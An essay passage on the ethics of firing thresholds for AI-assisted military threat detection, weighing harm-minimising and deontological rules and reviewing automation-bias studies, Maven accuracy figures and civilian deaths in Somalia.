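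Before the cameras turned, the figures might have been people burying a bomb, and the truck might have been making a late delivery. The close-ups show that the figures are children, but they don't fully establish whether the truck is a threat. The people in it are armed and it is on a direct course, which raises its threat level, but the police the software recommends calling might also arrive armed and in a truck.

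Suppose the truck carries four people. If they are attackers, they will kill six soldiers unless the guards fire first, which would kill all four. The camp's rule determines how likely an attack must be before the guards may fire.

### Minimising total harm

The simplest rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected harm, counting everyone equally. By the cost rule for thresholds, the guards should fire if the chance of an attack is above 40%. At 40%, firing would on average save 2.4 soldiers and kill 2.4 innocent people. This calculation leaves out the attackers' deaths. If those count too, the toll from firing is four deaths whoever is on the truck, and the threshold rises to 67%. Most people would leave them out because attackers have made themselves liable to defensive force, but that is a judgement about what people have done, which a count of deaths doesn't include.

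If its probabilities are accurate, a camp that follows this rule for years should see fewer deaths overall than it would under any other rule. Someone who did not know whether they would be a guard or a driver would have good reason to choose the rule.

The rule becomes harder to accept when more soldiers are at risk. If the truck might carry a bomb that would kill 60 people in a barracks, the threshold for firing falls to about 6%, so the guards could fire on a truck that was 90% likely to be carrying farmers. In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) objects to balancing military and humanitarian considerations this way because it would let soldiers intentionally kill people who are almost certainly civilians.

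A defender of the rule can argue that holding fire would lead to more deaths. Across a hundred such trucks, each with a 10% chance of carrying a bomb, holding fire would on average spare 360 innocent people but let 600 soldiers die. Anyone who still thinks the guards should hold fire must believe that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to prevent a death.

### Giving bystanders the benefit of the doubt

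In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar calls people deontologists if they think it is sometimes wrong to bring about the best outcome, for example by killing one person to use their organs to save five.

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) gives soldiers a duty of due care. Under the older doctrine of double effect, an attacker is not to blame for civilian deaths that are a side effect of hitting a military target, if they are unintended and not disproportionate. Under Walzer's revision, as explained in a 2009 exchange in The New York Review of Books, soldiers must also intend that the harm not happen and take steps to prevent it, even at some risk to themselves. Walzer's example is Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who threw grenades into cellars to clear them. Richards shouted a warning first in case civilians were inside, although any German soldiers there could have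 come out shooting.

Due care in this form protects bystanders near a real target, but the guards don't know whether they have a real target. Haque addresses that problem. At a minimum, he argues, soldiers may not intentionally kill someone unless they reasonably believe that the person is a combatant. In Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, he describes this minimum as a clear preponderance of reliable evidence. Above it, the certainty required rises with the harm that a mistake would do. Soldiers planning to kill someone who poses no immediate threat nearly always need conclusive reason to believe that the person is a combatant. The guards therefore couldn't shoot the distant figures even if the software estimated a 70% chance of a bomb, because they could keep everyone away from that side of the camp while they investigated.

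Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, gives another reason for caution. Allie, a demolition worker, blows up a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, inspectors have checked the building, and the chance that someone is inside is 1%. In another, Allie hears a voice that could be a television, and the chance is 80%. Lazar argues that the killing itself is a more serious wrong in the 80% case, not just that Allie is more to blame for it. By going ahead at 80%, Allie treats avoiding an innocent death as worth at most 1.25 times the profit from the demolition. Going ahead at 1% is consistent with valuing it at up to 100 times the profit.

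Lazar also argues that people have an interest in security, meaning that their survival shouldn't depend on luck. A camp that fires when the chance of attack is 40% makes everyone who drives fast on that road less secure, including those it never shoots at.

Under another principle of caution, "Don't know, don't kill", people are blameworthy if they kill a living thing while knowing that they cannot tell whether it has significant moral status, unless they believe that something of great moral importance compels them to. The guards' doubt is different because attackers and children both have moral status. If the principle also applies to their case, it forbids shooting the figures while there is time to look. Its exception would probably cover a guard who sincerely believes that the truck is about to ram the gate.

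A rule can be cautious without setting a fixed, very high standard of proof. Lazar (2018), in *In dubious battle*, concludes that applying the criminal courts' standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt" to killing faces insurmountable obstacles. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, also reject a single threshold, partly because it does not reflect how armed forces choose targets. One problem with such a threshold is that guards who had to be 95% sure a truck carried a bomb would have to let it reach the barracks if the likelihood was 90%.

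Lazar thinks it more promising to build deontological duties into decision theory. The camp could, for instance, count killing a bystander as five times as bad as failing to save a soldier. The threshold would then be 77% for the truck that threatens six soldiers, but only 25% for the truck bomb, because saving enough soldiers can outweigh killing bystanders whatever the multiplier. Haque's minimum would raise the truck-bomb threshold to just over 50%. That protects the farmers, but guards who put the chance of a bomb at 45% would have to leave 60 people in danger unless they could evacuate the barracks or block the road.

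### Putting the mission and one's own soldiers first

Asa Kasher, a philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, then Israel's chief of military intelligence, defended a rule more favourable to soldiers in the 2009 exchange. It applies where an army fights among civilians in territory it does not effectively control. Under their rule, the army must make serious efforts to spare civilians, but once it has done so, it has no justification for endangering soldiers to protect those who remain near the fighters. As an example of such efforts, they say Israel's army made more than 150,000 warning phone calls during its operation in Gaza that winter. They deny holding that the safety of "our" soldiers simply takes precedence over that of "their" civilians.

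Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, base their position on what a democracy owes its soldiers. A soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript in Israel, and is entitled to ask what justifies the danger. They imagine two countries that obey the laws of war equally well, one of which uses its own troops as cannon fodder, and argue that an ethics of war is incomplete if it doesn't distinguish between the two. They also hold that fighters who hide among civilians are the first to blame for the civilians' deaths.

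That last argument doesn't fit the children at the camp, because no attacker was hiding among them. An enemy who fights in civilian clothes makes every civilian harder to recognise, so the enemy may bear some responsibility, but much less than for using a family as cover. The rule also may not apply at the camp. Kasher and Yadlin say that where a state has effective control, it must use police methods, which allow no collateral damage. If the army has enough authority over the land around its camp to send for the police, it may have effective control there.

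In their reply, Avishai Margalit and Walzer object that warnings are not enough. Some people stay behind because they are old or sick, or are caring for someone who is. An army has to find out whether civilians have left, which usually puts soldiers at risk. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* summarises their view that a commander should weigh the civilians an attack endangers as if they were citizens of the commander's own state. In a later reply, they add that a state still owes its own citizens things, such as health care, that it does not owe foreigners. But they think citizenship is irrelevant when soldiers are the ones imposing the risk. A camp commander could test a threshold by asking whether it would be acceptable beside a village at home.

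Remote cameras remove part of this dispute because turning one towards the children puts no soldier in danger. Even under Kasher and Yadlin's rule, the officer has no excuse for not looking. The dispute remains when looking takes time. Suppose the guards put the chance of an attack at 50% and could wait for a clearer view. Waiting would let them recognise nine out of ten harmless trucks, but if the truck is hostile, one more soldier will die. On average, waiting would lead to 0.5 more soldier deaths than firing at once and would save 1.8 bystanders.

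A rule that minimises total harm requires the guards to wait. So does Haque's rule, which holds that soldiers must either accept whatever risk they need to become certain enough or hold their fire. If Kasher and Yadlin's rule extends from bystanders near a target to doubts about the target itself, it would not require the guards to wait. Walzer (2016), in *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, reads their position as not requiring soldiers to take any risk beyond what the mission demands. He notes that they also accept that attacks must be proportionate, which will sometimes rule out the attack that is safest for soldiers. He thinks "some risk" is the best guidance a philosopher can give. That may be enough for an officer who can judge each case, but software has to be given a specific number.

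The table shows how likely an attack must be before firing is permissible. The multipliers are only illustrations, and neither Haque nor Kasher and Yadlin propose any.

| Rule | Truck that would kill 6 soldiers | Truck bomb that would kill 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise total harm, leaving out attackers' deaths | 40% | 6% |
| Minimise total harm, counting attackers' deaths | 67% | 7% |
| Count killing a bystander as five times as bad as failing to save a soldier, and never fire without a preponderance of evidence | 77% | just over 50% |
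| Count the army's own soldiers three times | 18% | 2% |

### Whether failing to warn is a lighter wrong

If the guards shoot the children because of a false alert, the army has killed them, whereas if a missed alert lets the truck through, the attackers have killed the soldiers and the army has failed to stop them. Deontologists usually hold that duties not to harm people are stronger than duties to help them, which suggests that a missed alert is a less serious wrong than a false one.

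*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), a reply to Haque, disputes how much the difference between doing and allowing harm matters in war. It proposes a preponderance of the evidence as the threshold for attack, regardless of how many people are at risk, so the threshold would be just over 50% for both trucks. It argues that giving that difference extra weight above the threshold would count the same consideration twice. It adds that even if this were not double counting, the difference would matter little, because soldiers owe special duties to one another.

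Special duties make failing to warn worse, but they do less to justify killing on weaker evidence. Parents have a very strong duty to save their own child, but they may not kill someone else's child to do it. An officer who misses the truck can therefore gravely wrong the soldiers, even if the officer was not entitled to fire on it sooner.

When the decision is only whether to look again, a missed alert is a more serious failure than a false one. An officer who flags the children for a closer look does them no harm if the look is all that follows. Failing to flag the truck breaks a duty that the officer has taken on. Soldiers sleep because someone has promised to keep watch, so the officer is more like a lifeguard who fails to help a swimmer than a passer-by who does the same. If the camp replaced human sentries with the software, it also took away a protection that the soldiers used to have.

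A missed alert can also lead the army itself to kill civilians. In another of the white paper's scenarios, this would happen if an AI assistant failed to detect the school beside an enemy vehicle and the operator approved an attack.

### One threshold for looking and another for force

Supporters of any of these rules can set a low threshold for taking a second look and a high one for using force, instead of using one number for both decisions. The white paper's scenario roughly follows this approach. The software flags contacts from coarse aerial images, and the officer decides about force only after seeing a close-up.

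Suppose 1,000 groups and vehicles enter the outer perimeter in a month, 5 of them hostile. The first threshold is so low that the software flags nearly all the hostile ones and 10% of the harmless ones, or about 100. Checking each flagged contact for two minutes takes about three and a half hours a month. If the close-up check wrongly judges 2% of the flagged harmless contacts hostile, only about two of them will be in danger of attack.

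This works only if the second judgement is independent of the first. If whatever caused the software's error also misleads the officer in 30% of cases, about 30 harmless groups or vehicles will be in danger instead of two. Experiments are needed to measure how often human reviewers correct a machine, but the scenario's design already gives some reason for concern. The close-up appears alongside the software's threat analysis and recommended countermeasures, so the officer never sees the picture without them. The truck's direction also counts in both the first analysis and, together with the weapons, the second, so an officer who treats these as two separate confirmations counts the same evidence twice.

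A coalition air strike in Mosul in September 2015 shows how a second look can fail. As Just Security recounts, the coalition suspected that the Islamic State was using the homes of the Razzo family. Drones filmed the homes for 95 minutes over three days, and the footage showed unarmed men opening a gate for cars. Analysts interpreted this as "access control". They weren't surprised to see no weapons, because the group often hid them. The strike killed four members of the family. Haque objects that footage that fits a family home as well as it fits a headquarters does nothing to verify a target. Before taking a second look, the observer should be able to say what would count as a reason not to attack.

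At the camp, one officer could describe the close-up before seeing the software's label, and a different officer could decide whether to use force. The second officer would also need enough time and authority to refuse. These steps are impossible if the truck is 20 seconds away, so the camp would need barriers far enough out to slow it down.

In the scenario, the software notifies the guards automatically, so the low threshold also means that armed people are expecting trouble before anyone has looked at the contact. A commander could delay that notice for slow-moving groups on foot. The camp can also set intermediate thresholds for milder responses. Closing a gate delays a harmless driver by a minute, so it may be justified at a 5% chance of attack, while a warning shot needs more evidence. In the white paper, the system likewise recommends stronger measures only as a threat becomes more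 direct. This arrangement is compatible with all three rules, because it makes a harmless driver far less likely to die and a real attacker easier to stop.

The arrangement does nothing about attackers who blend in with normal traffic and never reach the first threshold.

### Whether to use the software at all

In *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military* (2023), Meerveld and colleagues argue that the debate about military AI focuses too much on autonomous weapons. They think AI can support every stage of military decision-making, and that people should weigh its flaws against human ones. If software would prevent mistakes that tired or biased officers make, refusing to use it also harms people. Lazar similarly notes that artificial agents can process far more information than people and cannot panic. But he warns that unless someone works out a decision theory for deontologists,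 future AI agents will all be consequentialists. At the camp, such agents would follow the rule of minimising total harm.

Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) that calm, systematic killing is not morally safer. They use the history of such killing to argue that autonomous weapons weaken the moral agency of those who kill and encourage people to devalue their targets. Their article is about autonomous weapons, but an officer who spends a night approving scores may also stop thinking of them as representing people.

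In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, Viveros Álvarez (2024) raises related concerns about software that only advises. Such software can misread what it has not seen before. If fighters misuse one school bus, for example, it may start treating all school buses as targets. It also produces recommendations so fast that people may approve them with little more than the press of a button. Even a small error rate can then endanger thousands of civilians.

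Software that lowers the error rate of strikes can still increase the number of wrong targets hit if it also helps an army strike more often. An army that makes 50 strikes a month with a 10% error rate hits 5 wrong targets. If software halves the error rate but helps the army make 500 strikes a month, the army hits 25 wrong targets, yet a commander who quotes only the error rate will call this an improvement.

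In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan grants that AI may find patterns people miss and reduce their mental load, but fears that speed reduces human judgement to a formality. She cites Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student and bystander killed by an American strike in Iraq in 2024. The Independent and Airwars identified him as the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. The case doesn't show whether the same strike without AI would have spared him.

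These objections are much stronger against software that finds targets for an offensive than against software that watches a camp. The attackers decide how many trucks drive at the camp's gate, so better detection does not give the guards 500 people to shoot. Without the software, a few sentries would have to watch several square kilometres, and a frightened sentry at dusk might fire at running children whom a zoom camera would have identified. Meerveld and colleagues' argument is convincing here, provided the software is used to tell people where to look. An army generating targets for an offensive can attack fewer of them and check each one properly, so giving up the extra speed is often the responsible choice.

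### What governments put first

Under the Pentagon's principle that AI should be governable, its AI systems must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people must be able to disengage or deactivate any that behave in unintended ways. Shooting the children and missing the truck would both be unintended consequences. The principle gives no guidance on how many errors of one kind a commander should accept to avoid the other.

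In its AI strategy memorandum of January 2026, the US Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, declares that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum does not define alignment. This claim is mainly about how quickly to develop and field AI, and it does not instruct guards to fire sooner. The department also orders its digital and AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the new directives, which suggests that older guidance should give way where the two conflict.

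The memo lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". A monthly board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks". The U.S. Navy says its own AI strategy pushes "risk determinations to the lowest level". That could leave decisions to people who know the mission but may know little about how the software fails.

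The argument for speed is serious, because soldiers can die while a useful detector waits for approval. But the memo, which covers everything from office software to "kill chain execution", gives no evidence for its claim that delay is the greater risk. It orders regular measurement of deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact, but not of mistaken attacks or missed threats. The published text does not discuss harm to bystanders.

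Other governments have ranked these aims more directly when interpreting the legal presumption that a person of doubtful status is a civilian. According to Just Security, France and the United Kingdom hold that this presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect troops, while the Netherlands gives the person the benefit of any doubt.

The American emphasis on speed could also make thresholds harder to set. The memo calls for the latest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. If the camp's software relied on such a model, each replacement could change what a given score means, and five hostile approaches a month would be too few to measure how often the new model misses them before the next one arrived.

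## Whether a machine with a human reviewer makes fewer mistakes

Armed forces usually answer worries about software errors by pointing to the person who reviews each flag. How much that person helps depends on whether they judge independently of the software. Suppose an officer at the coastal station reviews the 209 flags that the lenient setting produces in a month, 9 of which are true. The officer looks at each contact through a camera, confirms 95% of the true flags and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. About 46% of the confirmed flags are then true, compared with 4% of all flags before the review.

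Suppose the same officer is tired and accepts every second flag without looking, but still checks the others properly. Only about 8% of the confirmed flags would then be correct.

| What the reviewer does | True flags confirmed | False flags confirmed | Confirmed flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every flag | 8.6 | 10 | 46% |
| Accepts one flag in ten unseen and checks the rest | 8.6 | 29 | 23% |
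| Accepts half the flags unseen and checks the rest | 8.8 | 105 | 8% |
| Accepts every flag | 9 | 200 | 4% |

Skipping one check in ten halves the value of the review, because false flags far outnumber true ones. Even a careful reviewer adds to the misses, because rejecting 5% of true flags means dismissing a flag on a hostile boat about once every two months.

### Following wrong advice

Psychologists use the term automation bias for relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, either by following its wrong advice or by failing to act when it gives no alert. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied how people respond to worthless advice. In their first experiment, 135 people played the part of a drone operator. Each participant saw eight pictures in about five seconds, each marked with a symbol for enemies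 or for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot introduced itself as fallible, but nobody told the participants that it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed 58% of their identifications and 62% of their decisions about whether to fire. Their first answers were right 72% of the time, but their final answers after a disagreement were right only 54% of the time. The robot disagreed in half the trials, and participants almost always kept their answer when it agreed, so their final answers were right about 63% of the time overall, less often than if they had worked alone.

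The participants still used some judgement. Those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had been more confident to begin with, and people who had first seen civilians were less likely to change their minds than people who had first seen enemies. Participants could no longer see the symbol and never learned whether an answer was right, so they could not discover that the robot's answers were random. It isn't foolish for someone who is half sure to defer to a military robot they assume is probably reliable. Holbrook and colleagues did not try to reproduce real targeting procedures, and their result is most relevant to a reviewer who has no good evidence apart from the software's output, such as an officer looking at a blurred shape in fog.

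Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under. Each participant saw ten aircraft for 10 or 7 seconds each and identified them as friendly or enemy by the shape of the wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Half the recommendations were wrong. The researchers measured automation bias only in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

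In the easy rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer on that advice 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. Both figures understate the problem because they include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. In only the rounds with wrong advice, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. The rate must be higher still among people who were right until the AI contradicted them, because these rounds include some in which the participant's first answer was already wrong.

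The paper also gives two sets of figures for how often participants changed their answers at all. The rates are 23% for the public and 14% for the cadets in its summary tables, but 11.6% and 6.5% in a later passage. The higher pair covers every round in which participants received advice. The researchers don't explain the lower pair, which may cover only the easier rounds. In both sets, the cadets switched a little over half as often as the public. Neither set measures automation bias, because both include wrong answers that participants changed after good advice.

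### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful, though they accept that their design can't prove it. Military education is the more plausible of the two explanations. The cadets scored higher on knowledge of and experience with AI, but those scores did not predict who followed wrong advice, and the gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for the scores.

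The cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, against 52% for the public, which is close to chance. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. But practice scores did not predict the error in the model, so this is probably not the whole explanation. Timing may matter as well, because the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many people had seen chatbots give wrong answers confidently. The cadet result is also based on only 20 mistakes.

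Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The public made almost no distinction. The cadets' habit is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment "extensively tested" advice was wrong just as often as the other advice. A supplier's exaggerated test results might therefore mislead a well-trained officer more than an untrained one.

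Earlier work with professionals gives less reason to rely on training. *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), a simulator study of airline pilots by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues, found that crews of two made these errors about as often as pilots flying alone. Neither training about automation bias nor on-screen reminders to verify the automation made a measurable difference.

Kahn and colleagues add that an army can produce the same errors without any biased individuals if its staff follow standing procedures that place more trust in the software than its accuracy warrants.

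### When the labels made no difference

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues at the University of New South Wales found no automation bias in 2024 experiments with trainee officers of the Australian Defence Force, reported in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. Each trainee played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission and watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds each. In every clip a person produced either a weapon or a harmless object, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. Some clips had a correct label of the kind that image-recognition software adds, some had a wrong label and some had none.

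The labels made no significant difference to the decisions of the first 54 trainees. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need a label, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27 trainees. The labels still made no significant difference.

The trainees also made many mistakes. In one series, the harmless object was an oddly shaped camera. When the person wore military clothing and the label was wrong, the chance of a correct decision in the researchers' model was 94% if the object was a rifle but only 32% if it was the camera, so about two in three trainees would have shot someone who was holding a camera. The researchers also describe the trainees as hesitant to shoot, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate.

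The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real effect. In the blurred clips of the same series, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label, which would suggest that wrong labels helped. The difference was not statistically significant and is probably noise, but an experiment that can't distinguish a gap of 17 percentage points from noise also can't rule out a harmful effect of similar size.

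The trainees also had unusually good reason to be suspicious, because the researchers had deliberately put mistakes in the labels. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. Software that is nearly always right gives reviewers no such reason for suspicion. *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity* (2016), a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving the software may therefore make its reviewer less useful, although the two together may still make fewer mistakes.

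The three experiments disagree less than they seem to. The Australian trainees could watch the object and soon learned that labels could be wrong. The cadets had only a few seconds and a guide to help them. The drone operators, who deferred most, relied on a fading memory and got no feedback. People seem to rely on a machine when their own evidence is poor, which is also when they are least able to correct it. This is only a reasonable guess, because the experiments used different people and tasks. If so, a reviewer with a zoom camera on a clear day comes close to the first row of the table, and the same reviewer with a faint radar trace at night may be nearer the last.

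### Rejecting good advice

The opposite error is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right or more reliable than one's own judgement. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an airliner in 1988 after disregarding the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the plane.

In their own experiment, they report aversion in 45.1% of the public's easy rounds with AI advice and 44.4% of the cadets'. They conclude that people are more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice, but the figures don't support this. The AI was right in about half of those rounds, so 45% of all the rounds would be about 90% of the rounds with good advice. Participants are unlikely to have rejected good advice that often. The number almost certainly includes people who had already given the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed.

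The total number of rounds supports this reading. The 938 participants each played five easy rounds, with a four in nine chance of AI advice in each, which should produce about 2,080 rounds with advice. The researchers counted 2,108, so they are very unlikely to have left out the rounds where person and machine agreed. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. It therefore remains unclear how often officers reject correct flags. This matters a great deal at the coastal station, where each correct flag rejected is a hostile boat that the software had found.

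### When the machine is silent

None of these experiments tested the situation of the submarine's officer, who received no alert about the patrol boat. Kahn and colleagues say theirs could not, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues use the standard term, omission error, for a person's failure to act because the system gave no indication. Following wrong advice is a commission error.

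The best-known test of omission errors is Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students steered a simulated aircraft while watching several gauges. Half of them also had an aid that told them when a gauge needed attention. The aid was highly reliable, but it missed a few events that the gauges showed correctly. Students without the aid responded to 97% of those events, and students with it responded to 59%, because many of them didn't check the gauges unless the aid prompted them. Students also followed wrong prompts that the gauges contradicted.

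The coastal station's officers find far more hostile vessels with the software than without it, so the experiment is no reason to switch it off. But the experiment suggests that the officers will spend less time on unflagged contacts than they have available. If the commander is counting on those spare hours to find the tenth vessel, somebody has to make sure that the officers spend them checking unflagged contacts.

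A human reviewer may still miss contacts, because people overlook things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Haste explains part of this effect. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), found that the effect disappeared when people could take back an answer they had given too quickly. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used a harder search that resembled airport baggage screening, and found that people still missed many rare items when they could correct themselves.

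At the station's lenient setting, about 4% of flags are correct, which lies between Wolfe's two lower rates. If the officer therefore rejected a quarter of the true flags instead of 5%, the officer would miss about 2.3 hostile vessels a month in addition to the one the software misses. The total of about 3.3 is more than the 2.8 missed at the strict setting before anyone reviews its flags. Lowering the threshold to catch more threats would then have achieved little, because the added false alerts would have led the officer to reject more of the true ones.

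The problem is worse for random checks of unflagged contacts, because only about one in 9,800 of those contacts is hostile. If an officer who opens the hostile contact overlooks it 30% of the time, the chance of catching it drops from 18% to about 13%. Nobody has measured how often people miss something that appears once in 9,800 cases, and the true rate may be higher than 30%.

### When most alerts are false

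False alerts also change how people treat the next alert. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley tested this in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007). They distinguish compliance, which is responding when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is continuing other work when it is silent. Thirty-two students did a tracking task while an imperfect aid helped them monitor a second system. The aid's errors were mostly false alarms for some students and mostly misses for others.

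The aid that gave false alarms hurt overall performance more than the aid that missed things. It reduced both compliance and reliance, whereas the other seemed to reduce only reliance. Students who noticed misses rightly began to watch the raw data more closely. Officers at the coastal station would rarely make this correction, because they seldom learn of a miss. They learn from experience to doubt the machine's flags, but have no reason to doubt it when it flags nothing.

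People may also respond to an alarm about as often as it has proved true. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton (1995) gave participants alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and most participants responded at roughly those rates. An officer who did the same at the lenient setting would open only about 9 of the 209 flags. If the officer chose those flags without regard to their scores, usually none of them would be a hostile vessel.

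Air traffic control provides the best evidence against the fear that frequent false alerts lead people to ignore true ones. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts from real operations, each warning that two aircraft were getting too close. Nearly half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts, but there was no sign that they ignored true ones or reacted more slowly. They had often spotted the conflict and started to change an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

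Controllers could safely ignore false alerts because they were already watching the same aircraft and could tell which warnings mattered. A reviewer needs the same independence, but an officer probably can't have it if they first learn of a contact when the software flags it and 96% of their alerts are wrong.

### What the tests of Maven measured

Laboratory tasks can show how people err, but not how often users of a real system do. The most widely cited figures for the Maven Smart System are that it identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) repeats them in response to the strike on the school in Minab, but they are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, before the Iran war. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of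 the Bloomberg report, the figures come from tests, and the analysts worked with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's training images were mostly of deserts, and its success rate dropped in other surroundings. In bad weather or poor visibility, the rate fell below 30%.

Other accuracy figures for Project Maven vary even more. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports about 80% accuracy for people, vehicles and types of building in drone video, a week into the first combat trials in the Middle East at the end of 2017. Katrina Manson's book on the project puts the first generation of models below 30% in new terrain, and at times below 10%. An accuracy figure for Maven therefore means little unless the place, weather and kind of object are also given.

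More recent accounts are favourable but give no accuracy figure. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, an undated page from NGA, the US agency that runs Maven's image analysis, lists models that "meet or exceed human detection" among the objectives the agency has helped commands to achieve. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes dramatic improvement in productivity since exercises in 2023 and 2024, when about 20 people matched the output of a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2024, so 60% is probably too low for today's system, at least in familiar conditions, but the public can't tell by how much.

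The accuracy of an analyst working with Maven depends on how they divide the work, so neither the 60% nor the 84% figure measures it. Suppose that Maven alone would find 60% of objects and the analyst alone 84%, and that their misses are independent. If both search every image and combine their results, they find about 94%. If the analyst looks only at what Maven has flagged, they find about 50%, far fewer than the analyst would find alone.

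That comparison assumes an analyst has time to search everything, which real analysts don't. In 2022 a satellite company's technology chief told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's images. An analyst who can search only a tenth of the images finds about 8% of the objects, far fewer than the 50% found by reviewing Maven's flags. Whether adding the machine reduces misses therefore depends on what people would otherwise have looked at, and it may increase misses where they used to watch one harbour closely.

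In practice, the software and the human reviewer are also unlikely to miss targets independently, so the 94% is probably too high. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. Camouflage that works against software was usually designed to hide targets from people.

A high confidence score from the software can make a reviewer less careful. The same article describes an experimental US Air Force targeting program that in 2021 was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but gave its answers a confidence of 90%. CSIS says Maven speeds up decisions without sacrificing rigour because analysts still validate the AI's labels and can do so quickly, but it cites no count of errors. Analysts may be quick because the display shows them the right evidence, or because they have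 stopped looking for it.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

In principle, the number of people killed by mistake is a better test than accuracy on images. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) looks for a change in Somalia, where the US military had been fighting the militant group al-Shabaab for over a decade. According to Manson, the military introduced Maven's models at Baledogle airbase there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the counts for the two years on either side.

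| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so more strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths and deadlier strikes for about 19. The change per strike is less certain than the change in the total. One in seven of the earlier strikes is only about nine strikes, so few that a rise to one in five could easily be chance.

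Other things changed around the same time. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", though the White House would neither confirm nor deny it. This removed the requirement of near certainty that strikes there would not injure or kill noncombatants. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more deaths per strike, even without software.

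The dates make the effects of the changes harder to separate. The designation came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period already includes about nine months under the looser rules. If those rules caused the whole increase, the monthly counts should have jumped in spring 2017 rather than December, but two-year totals don't show when the counts rose.

There is also some doubt about whose strikes these were. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* treats Airwars' records as valuable but cautions that several forces operate in Somalia, and that a Somali official's reference to "international partners" need not mean the United States. More thorough reporting in later years could also have raised the count. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so nobody outside it can compare strikes that used Maven with those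 that didn't.

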